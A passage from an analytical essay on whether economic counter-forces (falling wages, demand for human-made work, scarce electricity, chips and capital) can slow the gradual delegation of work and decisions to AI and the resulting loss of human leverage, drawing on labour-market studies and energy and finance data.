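If all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing power, people receive half of all income when machines supply another 100 units. Their share falls to 10% when machines supply 900 units and to 1% when machines supply 9,900, although their wages buy the same amount in each case.

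How soon this might happen is unclear. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. To match the brainpower of eight billion people, machine capacity would have to double about 16 times on the lower estimate and about 23 times on the higher one. But AI may be able to do a bookkeeper's job with far less computing power than a whole brain's, in which case the labour share could fall much sooner.

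If computing power limits automation, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition, although wages in a given occupation can fall temporarily. If the need for better algorithms limits it instead, firms automate a task as soon as they discover how. Wages can then drop suddenly, leaving workers little time to move to other tasks.

### Chen's stress test

Lower pay also means less spending, which could push firms towards AI:

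*delegation → (−) labour income → (+) consumer demand → (−) pressure on profits → (+) delegation*

This loop has two minus links, so it is reinforcing. It starts with the same pay cuts that discourage delegation in the wage loop. Chen's preprint combines it with the creation of new tasks in an equation for the labour share:

*change in labour share = −(adoption × direct substitution) − (feedback × pressure on profits) + reinstatement*

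Reinstatement is the rate at which new tasks bring work back to people. It has a fixed part and a part that grows with AI capability, but with diminishing returns. In Chen's main calibration, AI has to become four times as capable for the second part to double.

The demand effect is large because Chen assumes that people spend 85% of income from work but only 15% of income from capital. Moving ten percentage points of national income from workers to owners therefore reduces consumption by seven points of GDP. Chen acknowledges estimates of 30–40% for capital income, and at 35% the loss would be five points. Falling prices could also offset some of the loss by letting people buy more with less money.

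Chen describes three regimes. In the first, new tasks return work to people at least as fast as AI takes it away. In the second, the labour share falls but settles above zero. In the third, which Chen calls explosive, the labour share reaches zero in finite time unless the government intervenes.

The printed proof does not establish where one regime ends and another begins. It gives the eigenvalue, a number whose sign shows whether the labour share returns to its resting point after a disturbance, as

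*λ = −[d·f′ − ρ′ + β·c̄]*

The system is stable when λ is negative. The term *d·f′* is the strength of displacement, *ρ′* is how much reinstatement responds to AI capability, and *β·c̄* is the demand feedback. Stronger displacement makes λ more negative and the system more stable, which is the reverse of the claim in the accompanying text. Removing the minus sign would not fix the proof, because the demand feedback, described in the text as stabilising, would then make the system less stable.

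Chen's formula for the explosive threshold doesn't follow from setting λ to zero either. With the paper's parameter values, the formula gives a threshold of roughly 44% annual growth in AI capability, yet Chen presents a 40% scenario as explosive. Chen therefore claims, but does not prove, that the three regimes could occur.

Chen also ran 2,000 simulations with varying assumptions. In the median simulation, new tasks absorbed the displacement, but about 14% of simulations produced a demand shortfall of more than 30%. These results depend on the ranges Chen chose, and Chen calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast. The calibration assumes that new tasks roughly offset automation when AI improves slowly, which Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1987–2017 suggest is optimistic.

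### Jobs and pay since 2022

If the wage loop were working well, pay in occupations exposed to AI would lag while employment held up. The best-known American data show almost the opposite.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) reported that employment was falling among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It uses payroll records covering millions of people from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, puts employment in this group 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

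The adjustment has come mostly through employment rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses. Employers may be reluctant to pay beginners much less than their colleagues, or may not want to train them at any wage if they expect AI to do the job soon. Some of those young people may have taken worse-paid work elsewhere, which pay data for the exposed occupations would not capture. But within those occupations, lower wages have not kept entry-level jobs open.

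Chen's stress test includes wage data for 22 broad occupation groups. Between 2019 and 2023, pay rose more slowly in groups with higher exposure to AI. However, a similar pattern existed from 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT, and the additional slowdown in the later period was not statistically significant.

Critics of the Canaries paper doubt that AI caused the fall in hiring. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertised jobs also declined more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They attribute it to the Federal Reserve, which was raising interest rates sharply at the time to cool the economy, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

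Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reports Brynjolfsson's reply that construction, one of the industries most sensitive to interest rates, has little exposure to AI. The gap has also kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or allow for remote work. They concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it predates generative AI, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Interest rates may have started the decline and AI prolonged it, but these data can't separate the two effects.

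Other American evidence is weaker. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. However, graduates who settle for a job outside their field count as employed, so a shortage of entry-level office jobs might not show up in these figures.

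European studies disagree as well. The ifo Institute in Germany found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen 14% since the third quarter of 2022, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Total employment in the most exposed occupations rose slightly. But Eurofound, an EU agency, found that hiring in occupations that use a lot of AI had slowed by similar proportions for younger and older workers.

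In France, the decline in hiring may extend to experienced people. The credit insurer Coface and a French jobs observatory compared vacancies with their level just before ChatGPT's release. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that an occupation with ten percentage points more exposure to AI had 12.4% lower growth in vacancies than others in its sector, with no significant difference by experience. The researchers do not claim that AI caused this, but they note that firms can reduce their workforce quietly by postponing recruitment or not replacing people who leave.

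Employers seldom say they have cut jobs because of AI. An OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries found that 11% of those using AI had reduced staff in the previous year, and only 9% of that group, or about 1% of all employers using AI, said AI was the main reason (Biznis Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*). Another 39% of employers using AI had added staff, though not necessarily because of AI.

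New tasks are even harder to detect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* observes that studies of this kind examine existing occupations, so they could miss new ones. The Canaries update does find that employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers, especially experienced ones. That fits with people taking on new work, but their existing work may have become more valuable instead.

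AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations without yet displacing workers across the economy. The wage loop has therefore had only a mild test, and early signs suggest that hiring responds before pay does.

### A job without leverage

When the AI costs $50 an hour and the clerk earns $25, her employer loses at least $25 for every hour it has to use the AI in her place, and she can use that loss to bargain. If the AI's price falls to $10 and she accepts $10, the employer would pay only the expense of switching to replace her. She still has her job, but she can gain very little by threatening to leave.

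The wage loop keeps people employed by lowering their pay, and it works best when workers can't refuse. Unlike a strike or a protest, it doesn't require people to have leverage. Employers would respond to cheap labour even in a country where people had lost every other means of influence.

Low pay also weakens other sources of leverage. If every clerk in a city kept her job but earned $10 instead of $25, employment figures would not change, but the clerks' total pay would fall by 60%. The government would collect less tax from them, shops would depend less on them as customers, and a union would find it harder to build a strike fund.

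New tasks that only people can do offer better protection, because employers have no substitute if people refuse to do them. Even low-paid work can carry influence if it comes with authority. A judge whose rulings bind the government, for example, has leverage that her salary doesn't reflect. We therefore can't infer much about disempowerment from the number of jobs people keep unless we know which jobs they are.

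Restrepo suggests that universal income payments or public ownership of computing power could share out the wealth of an AGI economy. Either might replace lost wages, but would not restore the leverage workers get from being able to withhold their work. He notes that if half of today's workers stopped working, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". A general strike in that economy could fail even if everyone had a job.

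## The premium for human-made goods and human service

The wage loop keeps people employed by lowering their wages. They could keep their jobs on better terms if customers were willing to pay extra for human work.

The human premium is the extra amount a buyer pays because a person made a product or performed a service. It is separate from any premium for quality, and only the human premium can protect work that AI does as well as people. Suppose a handmade mug sells for $40 and a factory mug for $25. If buyers pay $10 of the difference for a better glaze, the human premium is the other $5. If a machine could match the glaze, the $10 would disappear but the $5 would remain.

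Cheaper AI goods affect spending on people in two ways. They tempt buyers to switch away from human-made goods, which increases delegation. They also leave buyers with more money, some of which may go to people:

*delegation → (−) price of AI goods → (−) money left over → (+) spending on human-made goods → (−) delegation*

This loop has an odd number of negative links (three), so it is balancing. Kulveit and colleagues expect switching to AI-made work to outweigh this effect in culture, leaving human creators with niche markets.

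### Same object, different label

Researchers can isolate the human premium by showing people the same object under different labels. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) found in four studies that people liked products more when the label said handmade instead of machine-made. Much of the effect came from a feeling that handmade products symbolically "contain love". The handmade label made people more eager to buy gifts for loved ones, but not for more distant recipients. People also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the product that worked best. *Does 'Made With Love' Really Sell?*, a SheThePeople article by the researchers behind a later study, reports that such labels appeal to some shoppers and leave others indifferent. This kind of premium may help sell gifts, but most household spending is more practical.

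*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) describes six experiments, with nearly 3,000 participants, in which people valued art labelled human-made above art labelled AI-made, even when the AI had only assisted a person. Columbia Business School reports that a human-made label raised the value of a picture when people compared it with AI art, but not when nobody mentioned AI. The premium could therefore grow as AI pictures become more common and remind buyers of the alternative.

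Blind tests instead vary the work and remove the label. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked 1,634 people to tell poems by well-known poets from ChatGPT's imitations. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI poems more highly overall, but gave any poem lower marks if they believed AI had written it. The researchers suspect that non-experts preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand. For these readers the quality premium was negative, and the human premium depended on knowing who had written each poem.

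### Ratings and bids

Ratings may not predict what people buy, because giving a low rating costs nothing. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) therefore used real money. The researchers had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to 654 Americans. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the other half read that ChatGPT had. The story broke off in the middle, and participants stated how much of a 50-cent bonus, and how many minutes of typing, they would give up to read the ending. Whether they got it depended on a randomly drawn price, so they had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them.

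The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. Average bids in the two groups differed by only 0.2 cents, or 1.1%, which could easily be due to chance. The amount of time people offered was also almost the same. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even their bids hardly depended on the label.

The study's design may have hidden some of the premium. Readers halfway through a story want to know how it ends, and nobody offered them a human-written ending instead. They also bid in private, so they could not gain admiration by buying human work.

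A different experiment did find a premium. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, ran it with Graelin Mandel, using real bids for art prints. Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* that being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% if a person had made it and by 21% if AI had. Those figures measure the value of exclusivity, not the human premium itself, but Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that bidders also valued a one-off print by a person much more than one by AI. In the same interview, he said exclusivity made no difference to the value of the AI prints, which doesn't match the 21% in his essay.

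If both experiments are right, people pay a larger premium for human work when they can own something unique than when they are reading a text that anyone can copy. That would help painters more than novelists. Heinrich et al. (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a further test for June and July 2026. In auctions of artworks and of mugs with poems on them, some bidders learn that a person made the work and others learn that AI did.

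### When AI goods become 100 times cheaper

A premium that stays fixed in dollars would not support many potters. If the price of a factory mug fell from $25 to 25 cents, a buyer who pays $5 extra for a handmade one would pay $5.25 instead of $30. For potters to keep their income, buyers would have to pay a larger premium as factory mugs got cheaper.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *s*, which measures how readily buyers swap one good for another. If AI goods become 1% cheaper relative to human-made ones, buyers increase the quantity of AI goods they buy, relative to human-made ones, by about *s*%. For buyers who would spend equally on both at equal prices, the share of spending that goes to human-made goods is

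*1 / (1 + (pa/ph)^(1−s))*

where *pa* is the price of AI goods and *ph* the price of human-made goods. Suppose AI goods become 100 times cheaper. At *s* = 0.5, buyers take 10 times as many of them relative to human-made goods. They pay a hundredth of the price for each, so they spend a tenth as much on AI as on people, and the human share rises to 91%. At *s* = 2, they take 10,000 times as many and spend 100 times as much on AI as on people, so the human share falls to 1%.

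| *s* | Human share if AI goods are 10 times cheaper | Human share if AI goods are 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 61% |
| 1.1 | 44% | 39% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% |

The direction depends on whether *s* is above or below 1. The label experiments don't show which, because they measure the premium at one price. Estimating *s* would require bids for the human version at several prices of the AI version. Imas told Patel that economists lack data on how demand responds to prices. He suggests asking people what they would pay for a fully automated service, then for the same service with one task left to a person, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis.

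A weak taste for human work could still be enough. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, gives an example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines that machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work can add at most one more:

*satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))*

*K* is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, and *L* is the quantity of human work, which is fixed because the number of people is limited. Prices reflect how much people value one more unit. If *L* is 1, human work's share of spending rises from 9% when *K* is 1 to 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. The share rises because people have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing to them, while human work such as a concert is worth as much as before.

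### The case for scarce human contact

Clara Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an "emerging consensus" that relationships will be what people have left once machines can do everything else. Imas makes the most detailed economic case. He expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer buys. This sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality staff as well as artists.

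Imas's precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As machines made food cheaper, people spent more of their money on other things because they could eat only so much. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. The share formula includes prices but not incomes, so it may understate future spending on human-made goods and human service. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much higher for dining out, entertainment and education.

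These figures mix the two premiums, however. A rich family that hired a maths tutor in 2022 may have specifically wanted a person, or may only have wanted a good tutor, who at the time had to be a person. The same ambiguity applies to the nearly 50 million Americans whom Imas counts in education, care, hospitality and similar work. Their jobs show how much people spent on services that machines could not yet perform well.

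His example of Starbucks has the same problem. The company automated more and cut staff in its cafés, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and better seats, which don't require a barista. The company also hasn't rejected automation, and told Fortune (2026) that it will expand AI wherever it helps staff with their craft and their contact with customers.

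Imas accepts that the labour share may fall a long way and argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He is more worried about poorer countries that depend on making standard goods for richer ones.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, are more cautious. They use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that customers want a human to do even though a machine could do it better and more cheaply, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. These jobs can last only if customers can tell people from machines, still prefer people when machines perform as well or better, and have enough income to pay for human work. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that the preference will always hold. They write that insisting on human drivers may seem "brutish" if self-driving vehicles kill far fewer people. They think nostalgic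 jobs could keep wages above subsistence, but only if enough of them survive.

### Competition from goods nobody has invented yet

Trammell describes how people could come to spend nearly all their money on human service, then argues that they probably won't. He writes that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend nearly everything on singers. A thousand years later, people still spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors kept producing things like cars and phones that no number of horses could replace. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of US GDP, and its wages make up less than 0.6%.

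The share formula illustrates his point. At *s* = 0.5, with AI goods 100 times cheaper, human-made goods receive 91% of spending. If inventors add nine more kinds of AI goods at the same price, and buyers give each the same weight as the first, the human share falls to 50%. With 100 kinds of AI goods in all, it falls to 9%. AI systems that could do research might invent new kinds quickly.

Imas replies that industrial goods displaced artisans when most households were too poor to pay extra for handmade shirts and chairs. He expects spending to shift back towards human-made goods and human service once basic goods are cheap enough. In a comment on the essay, Trammell responds that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend a negligible share on human performers. Performers are only a small part of Imas's relational sector, but the human premium is easiest to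 separate from quality in their case. Imas's prediction is more plausible for years when existing goods get cheaper faster than new ones appear.

Time is also a constraint, because even a free theatre ticket takes an evening to use. If an evening at the theatre is worth $30 to someone, and an evening of AI entertainment is worth $50 to her after subtracting its price, she will turn down the free ticket however rich she is. Trammell makes the same argument about appetite and space at home, since a human-cooked meal or handmade chair takes the place of another meal or chair. This objection doesn't apply where human contact is the reason for spending the time, as it may be for someone visiting a priest.

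### Proving that a person did the work

Korinek and Juelfs's first condition, that customers can tell people from machines, is already failing for text and images. Readers can't watch a novel being written the way café customers can watch a barista make coffee. If a reader would pay $5 extra for a book they were certain a person wrote, but believes that one label in five is false, the label is worth only $4 to them.

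The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, started a "Human Authored" mark for its members in January 2025 and opened it to all authors with books published in the United States in early 2026. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, authors must verify their identity and sign an agreement that no more than a trivial amount of the text comes from AI, and non-members pay $10 per title. The Guild does not check the books because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. It relies on a public database, reports from readers and the threat of legal action. According to The Straits Times' *Who wrote your book?*, about 6,500 titles had the mark by the 2026 Frankfurt book fair.

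Other schemes check works more thoroughly. Librinova, a French self-publishing company, runs each book through detection software and has an auditor read it and interview the author. It has approved about 200 works. This makes lying harder, but it costs more and depends partly on software that can wrongly flag honest writers' work. When an anonymous account used AI-detection websites to accuse the novelist Thelyson Orelien of using AI, he denied it but still lost his place in the running for France's top literary prize. PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026) describes sceptics wrongly dismissing a shoot by the photographer Robert Wilson as AI-made.

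Buyers also face a confusing choice of labels. The BBC counted at least eight initiatives, according to PetaPixel. Some of their logos can be downloaded with little scrutiny, The News International reports in *Global push grows for ‘Human-Made’ labels as AI use expand*. The Writers' Union of Canada added its own programme in November 2026. One of the first questions it faced was how it would verify that authors were honest, according to *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026).

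Organisations must also decide how much AI help to allow. When the Authors Guild expanded its scheme, it said that authors could use AI for brainstorming and outlining without disqualifying a book. In its FAQ, the Guild now accepts this only "at a very high level" and says that using AI to develop characters and plot goes against the spirit of the mark. If most writers come to use AI for such work, the Guild will have to either certify few books or accept ones that AI helped to write.

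### Who would earn the premium

Recordings let a few people satisfy a preference that might otherwise support many jobs. If a million students each paid $10 for one lecturer's recorded course, their wish for a human teacher would create one job that brought in $10 million. If they instead wanted classes of 20, with teachers who knew their names, that would create 50,000 jobs. Trammell warns that a few top entertainers could be all that keeps the labour share above a negligible level, while everyone else's share keeps falling. Nursing and childcare are less exposed to this risk because each worker can care for only a few people at a time.

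Customers also need an income. Patel points out that money people spend on AI goods leaves the human economy, because machines don't buy things from people. Even if people spent 91% of their earnings on one another's work, $100 would shrink to about $39 after ten rounds of spending unless some of the rest came back to them through investments or government payments.

The premium also limits workers' bargaining power, just as the AI's price limited the clerk's. If a café charges $6 for a barista's coffee and could charge $5 for a machine's, a strike would cost it at most $1 a cup. The café could also hire other people, because customers who want a human barista seldom insist on a particular one.

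A preference for human judges and lawmakers would protect few jobs, but because those jobs carry authority, it could protect more human influence than keeping every human barista.

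## Limits of energy, computing power and capital

Even where customers don't mind whether a person does the work, AI can take it over only if there is enough electricity, hardware and money to run it. A shortage of any of these makes AI more expensive, which gives firms a reason to leave work with people.

Systems thinkers call this pattern limits to growth, one of several that Peter Senge made popular in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). A reinforcing loop runs until it meets a scarce input, and then a balancing loop slows it. This loop drives the growth:

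*delegation → (+) AI revenue → (+) investment in data centres → (+) computing power → (+) delegation*

And this one slows it:

*delegation → (+) demand for computing power → (+) price of computing power → (−) delegation*

If thousands of insurers hand their claims letters to AI, data centres fill up and the price of computing rises, so some insurers leave the complicated claims with their staff. This is a true balancing loop because doubling delegation would raise the price further, and it works without votes, lawsuits or strikes.

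A high price also encourages suppliers to build more:

*price of computing power → (+) new chip factories and power plants → (−) price of computing power*

This loop is also balancing, but it brings the price back down, so it gradually removes the obstacle to delegation. Senge advises managers who meet a limit to remove it instead of pushing harder for growth, and AI companies are trying to remove theirs. How long scarcity holds delegation back therefore depends mainly on how long new supply takes to arrive.

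### Electricity and the wait for a connection

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) projected in April that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its November outlook gives 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Both figures imply growth of about 15% a year. In the April projection, electricity use by data centres built for AI grows faster, by about 25% a year, and roughly triples to 465 TWh.

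At 3% of world electricity supply, the immediate problem for data centres is getting power to the right place. In Texas, requests from large projects waiting for a grid connection, most of them data centres, totalled 63 gigawatts in December 2024 and more than 230 by January 2026. The total had roughly doubled since January by Governor Abbott's audit in August. Developers will never build much of this capacity, and the IEA warns that such queues are a poor guide to future demand, but they do show how far behind grid planners are.

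Transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines about five, and a grid connection takes five to ten in many places. New transmission can take three to five times as long as a power plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Some American developers plan to burn gas on site instead of waiting for a grid connection, but the IEA calculates that to keep the supply reliable they would need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their data centres use.

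Construction has continued despite these delays. Asianet Newsable reports that the potential capacity of 93 large AI sites tracked by the agency grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. Many governments are also helping to remove the limits. At least 37 US states offered tax incentives for data centres in late 2025, and the European Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years.

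### How long will the memory shortage last?

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data quickly but takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Analysts estimate that memory production can equip at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. That is roughly enough for the IEA's central projection, but not for faster growth.

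Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by years. SK Hynix, one of three companies that make about 90% of the world's main type of computer memory, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. The company has an interest in that forecast. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that its quarterly revenue reached a record $78.3 billion, and *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (TechRadar, 2026) adds that memory makers need to reassure investors that AI is not a bubble. The research firm TrendForce expects prices to steady by mid-to-late 2027 and fall in 2028, according to *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). New factories should be open by then, and high prices have already put off buyers of consumer electronics.

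TrendForce's forecast is more believable given how shortages usually end, although the makers know their own order books better. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) even identifies later overcapacity as a risk. A glut would make computing cheaper, and firms that had postponed delegating work to AI could then catch up quickly.

Shocks can also interrupt supply. Chipmakers need helium as a coolant to make high-performance AI chips, and they have no substitute for it. The 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged production in Qatar, which had supplied about a third of the world's helium. Manufacturers have coped by using stockpiles and other suppliers.

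### Lenders turn cautious

An advanced AI data centre costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt, including its computers. The IEA reports that the largest cloud companies and some smaller rivals planned to spend $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. That spending would use up almost all the cash their businesses generate. The agency estimates that the world will need to invest $3.9 trillion in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay without outside investors. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to account for 1.9% of US GDP in 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

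Borrowing has filled the gap. Issuance of AI-related debt passed $500 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, but investors have been selling this debt since October. Over the three months to early December, the median spread, which is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a very safe one, rose by 1.18 percentage points for data-centre projects but by only 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The yield on unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, reached about 17.5%, but the company still expected to pay only 7% to 7.5% on a loan backed by Nvidia chips.

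Some lenders may be nearing the limit of what they can lend to the AI sector. In *Wall Street's AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, a senior banker at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was close to that limit. More than 30 people involved in financing data centres agreed that raising money had become much harder within months. The shortages also make each other worse. In late November, S&P downgraded Edged Compute's bonds after delays in power transmission pushed the opening of its Chicago facility into 2028.

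The supply of capital, unlike the supply of electricity, depends on what people expect:

*investor confidence → (+) investment → (+) computing power → (+) delegation → (+) AI revenue → (+) investor confidence*

This loop is reinforcing, so it can also run backwards. If revenue disappoints, lenders withdraw, developers cancel projects, and AI companies have less computing power to sell. So far, though, lenders have mostly penalized weaker borrowers. Investors were also cautious a year earlier, when the market value of the big cloud companies stopped rising after October 2025, but those companies still planned to spend far more, partly because they could borrow. Borrowing would be harder if lenders lost confidence in them as well.

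### Why a fixed input is not a fixed ceiling

The amount of work AI can do depends on how efficiently it uses its inputs. For electricity,

*AI work = energy × AI work per unit of energy*

Suppose the electricity available to AI grows 20% a year and the work AI does per unit of energy triples each year. The ceiling on AI work then rises 3.6-fold a year (1.2 × 3), or about 600-fold in five years. Even if the electricity supply stopped growing, the ceiling would rise 243-fold over those five years.

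The threefold gain is only an assumption. Published measurements, which the IEA brings together, vary widely because they measure different things:

| What improved | Gain per year | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Work per watt of leading AI chips | 1.3 to 1.4 times | Training and running |
| Computing needed to reach a given level of language ability | about 2.8 times | Mainly training |
| Energy per AI task, in recent years | at least 10 times | Running |
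| Energy per typical text prompt to Google's Gemini, year to May 2025 | 33 times | Running |

Google measured its own product over one unusually good year, so the last figure is a poor basis for a forecast. With only the chip gains, the ceiling in the illustration would rise about 1.6-fold a year. Companies have to buy new chips to get those gains, and a memory shortage makes that harder. Better software can get more work from the chips they already have.

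A company trains a given model once, however many customers use it, so a shortage of computing power for training delays better models. Running a model takes energy for every task, so a shortage of energy limits how much work firms can delegate to existing models. The IEA finds that running models now takes more energy than training them.

Newer uses of AI offset some of the savings. The same source puts a short text answer from one mid-sized model at about 0.05 watt-hours, and a task in which an AI agent plans several steps and reasons at length at about 50 watt-hours. If efficiency tripled each year, it would take more than six years for the agent's task to use as little energy as the short answer does today. With a tenfold gain each year, it would take three years. Cheaper AI also attracts more use, an effect called the Jevons paradox, which is one reason total consumption keeps rising.

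Even so, electricity is a loose limit on office work by AI agents. At 50 watt-hours each, 465 TWh would power about nine trillion agent tasks a year, or roughly ten every working day for each of the world's 3.6 billion workers. The actual number would be lower, because the 50 watt-hours cover only the main chips and some of the electricity would go to cooling and training. An agent doing a whole day's work might also need far more energy than one doing a task of a few steps. But the estimate assumes no efficiency gains before 2030, and any gains would raise the number of tasks.

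### Scarce AI can still make the important decisions

Scarce energy, computing power and capital limit how much AI is used, but people's influence depends on which decisions AI makes. Suppose a city council makes 100,000 decisions a year. Nearly all are minor, such as those on parking permits, but 100 decisions on budgets, housing and large contracts commit 80% of its money. If the council can afford AI for only one decision in a thousand, it may gain most by using it for those 100. AI would then make 0.1% of the decisions and direct 80% of the spending. If computing later became cheaper, AI could take over the parking permits too, with little further effect on who runs the city.

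The memory market shows how a shortage favours the most valuable uses. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that AI data centres will take about 70% of the world's supply of ordinary and high-bandwidth computer memory in 2026. Gamers pay $4,920 more than the original $1,999 price for Nvidia's best consumer graphics card. This is evidence about who can pay, which is not quite the same as evidence about authority. The highest bidder for computing might be a film studio making special effects, and councillors might be more reluctant to give up control of their budget than of parking permits.

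Scarce computing can also protect workers' leverage, because an employer who cannot afford enough AI still needs staff, as in the earlier example of the bookkeeper. But it offers almost no protection against the political uses of AI that worry Kulveit and colleagues. Suppose a government tried to predict unrest by running 100 text prompts a day about each of 50 million citizens. At 0.34 watt-hours per prompt, OpenAI's figure for an average ChatGPT query, this would take about 70 megawatts, less than half a percent of the 17 gigawatts at the large AI sites. So even if scarce computing kept clerks employed, the government could use a tiny share of the available computing power to stop them striking.

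### Would a crash buy time?

A long shortage or a financial crash could still matter greatly if it gave institutions time to adapt. Meadows argues that slower growth gives balancing loops time to work. This bears more directly on human influence than the New York Times argument, relayed by The Week, that a slower pace might make the AI industry "more sustainable". In the earlier example, delegation grew eightfold during the three years a restriction took to arrive. If a crash froze delegation for two of those years, delegation would only double. If there is a threshold beyond which people can no longer enforce restrictions, that difference could determine whether the restriction is still enforceable when it arrives.

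A crash might not stop delegation to AI from growing, however. Britain's railway shares collapsed after 1845, but the network grew from about 2,000 miles to more than 6,000 by 1850, and trains kept running after many investors had lost their money. Data centres could also keep operating after their developers went bankrupt. If one that cost $45 billion sold for $15 billion, the buyer could charge much less for computing and still make a profit. Firms trying to cut costs in a recession might then hand more work to existing models, even while a lack of money delayed the next ones.

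Legislators might also respond to the wrong problem. After the crash of 1929, Congress regulated banks and stock exchanges, and after the corporate scandals that followed the dot-com crash, it tightened the rules on company accounts. A crash in AI debt could lead to stricter lending rules that do nothing about delegation to AI. A long shortage would delay disempowerment more reliably because it keeps computing expensive, but every gain in efficiency would shorten the delay.

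Evidence for the optimistic case would have to show that scarcity slowed the delegation of decisions to AI as well as construction. Researchers could compare firms that had to pay rising prices for computing with similar firms that had locked in lower prices. If both groups delegated the same decisions to AI, the shortage would have done little to delay disempowerment.

They would also have to check how institutions used any time they gained. For example, the EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI are due to apply in December 2027, around when TrendForce expects memory prices to have steadied. The delay will have been useful if, by then, regulators have the staff and technical standards to enforce those duties, and hospitals and banks have kept training people who can overrule an AI system. If computing gets cheaper while those posts are still empty, delegation to AI could continue as it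 would have without the delay, only a few years later.

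## Whether counter-forces need the leverage they protect

Time gained from scarce electricity or a financial crash helps only if people still have the power to use it. The best defence of the disempowerment maps is that they might not, because counter-forces depend on human leverage and delegation erodes it. This is the dependence argument:

1. Counter-forces work through things people can withhold or command, such as labour, votes, spending, lawsuits and revolt.
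2. Delegation makes these things count for less.
3. So counter-forces weaken as delegation proceeds.
4. They will not act strongly enough before then.
5. So they delay disempowerment without preventing it.

The first step has to cover nearly every counter-force, since a single one that needed nothing from people might be enough to stop delegation. The third doesn't quite follow from the first two, because people who are losing influence may fight harder with what they have left. Without the fourth, the conclusion fails even if the first three are true, because a union that will be powerless in ten years, for example, can still win a contract this year.

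### Why governments need people

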